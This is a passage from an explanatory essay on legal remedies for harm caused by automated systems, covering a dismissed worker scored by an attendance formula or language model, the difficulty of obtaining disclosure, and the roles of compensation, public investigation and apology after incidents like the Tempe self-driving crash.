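A supplier may be liable alongside the employer. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as employers' agent by screening people out. The judge did not decide whether the claim was true.

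The handler would mainly struggle to prove her case, especially where employers can dismiss people at will and she must show an illegal reason. American federal rules forbid employers to count protected family leave against an employee, so if her six days qualified, the office's formula would be strong evidence. Removing those days from both her target and her scheduled attendance raises her score from 0.70 to about 0.96, so the absence alone put her below the threshold for dismissal.

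She could do this calculation only if she knew that a score existed and could obtain the formula. With a language model, there may be no formula. An expert could run the model on her file with and without the absence, but would need the same model version, instructions and records, all of which the employer holds. Notice requirements such as those in California's SB 947 help people learn that a score exists. To get the other information, she would usually have to sue and ask the court to order disclosure, which few people who have just lost their income can easily afford.

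### Blame, explanation and apology

Compensation can pay for treatment and replace lost wages, but victims often want more than money. Strict liability and compulsory insurance are good at delivering compensation because nobody has to prove wrongdoing first, but this also means a family may be paid without any public finding that the company did wrong. Punitive damages, such as the $200 million against Tesla, do express blame, but they would be inappropriate if the company had taken every reasonable care.

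A body other than the court that awards compensation can explain what went wrong. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash explained it far better than the criminal case did. Britain's 2024 Act provides for similar inspectors, whose job is to reduce future risks rather than establish liability. No such agency investigates individual dismissals. If an employer settles a claim confidentially, the handler may be paid without ever learning how the program scored her, and her colleagues won't learn that anything was wrong.

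Companies are often reluctant to apologise because they fear a court will treat the apology as an admission. Under England's Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. An apology can also make sense when nobody was careless. In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of the driver if he felt only the regret a bystander would feel. A self-driving car can't feel regret, but somebody who decided to put it on the road can visit the victim and acknowledge what it did.

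The handler has more reason to expect an apology, because her dismissal was avoidable. She may also want her job back. British tribunals can order an employer to reinstate someone but rarely do, so an employee who wins usually gets only money.
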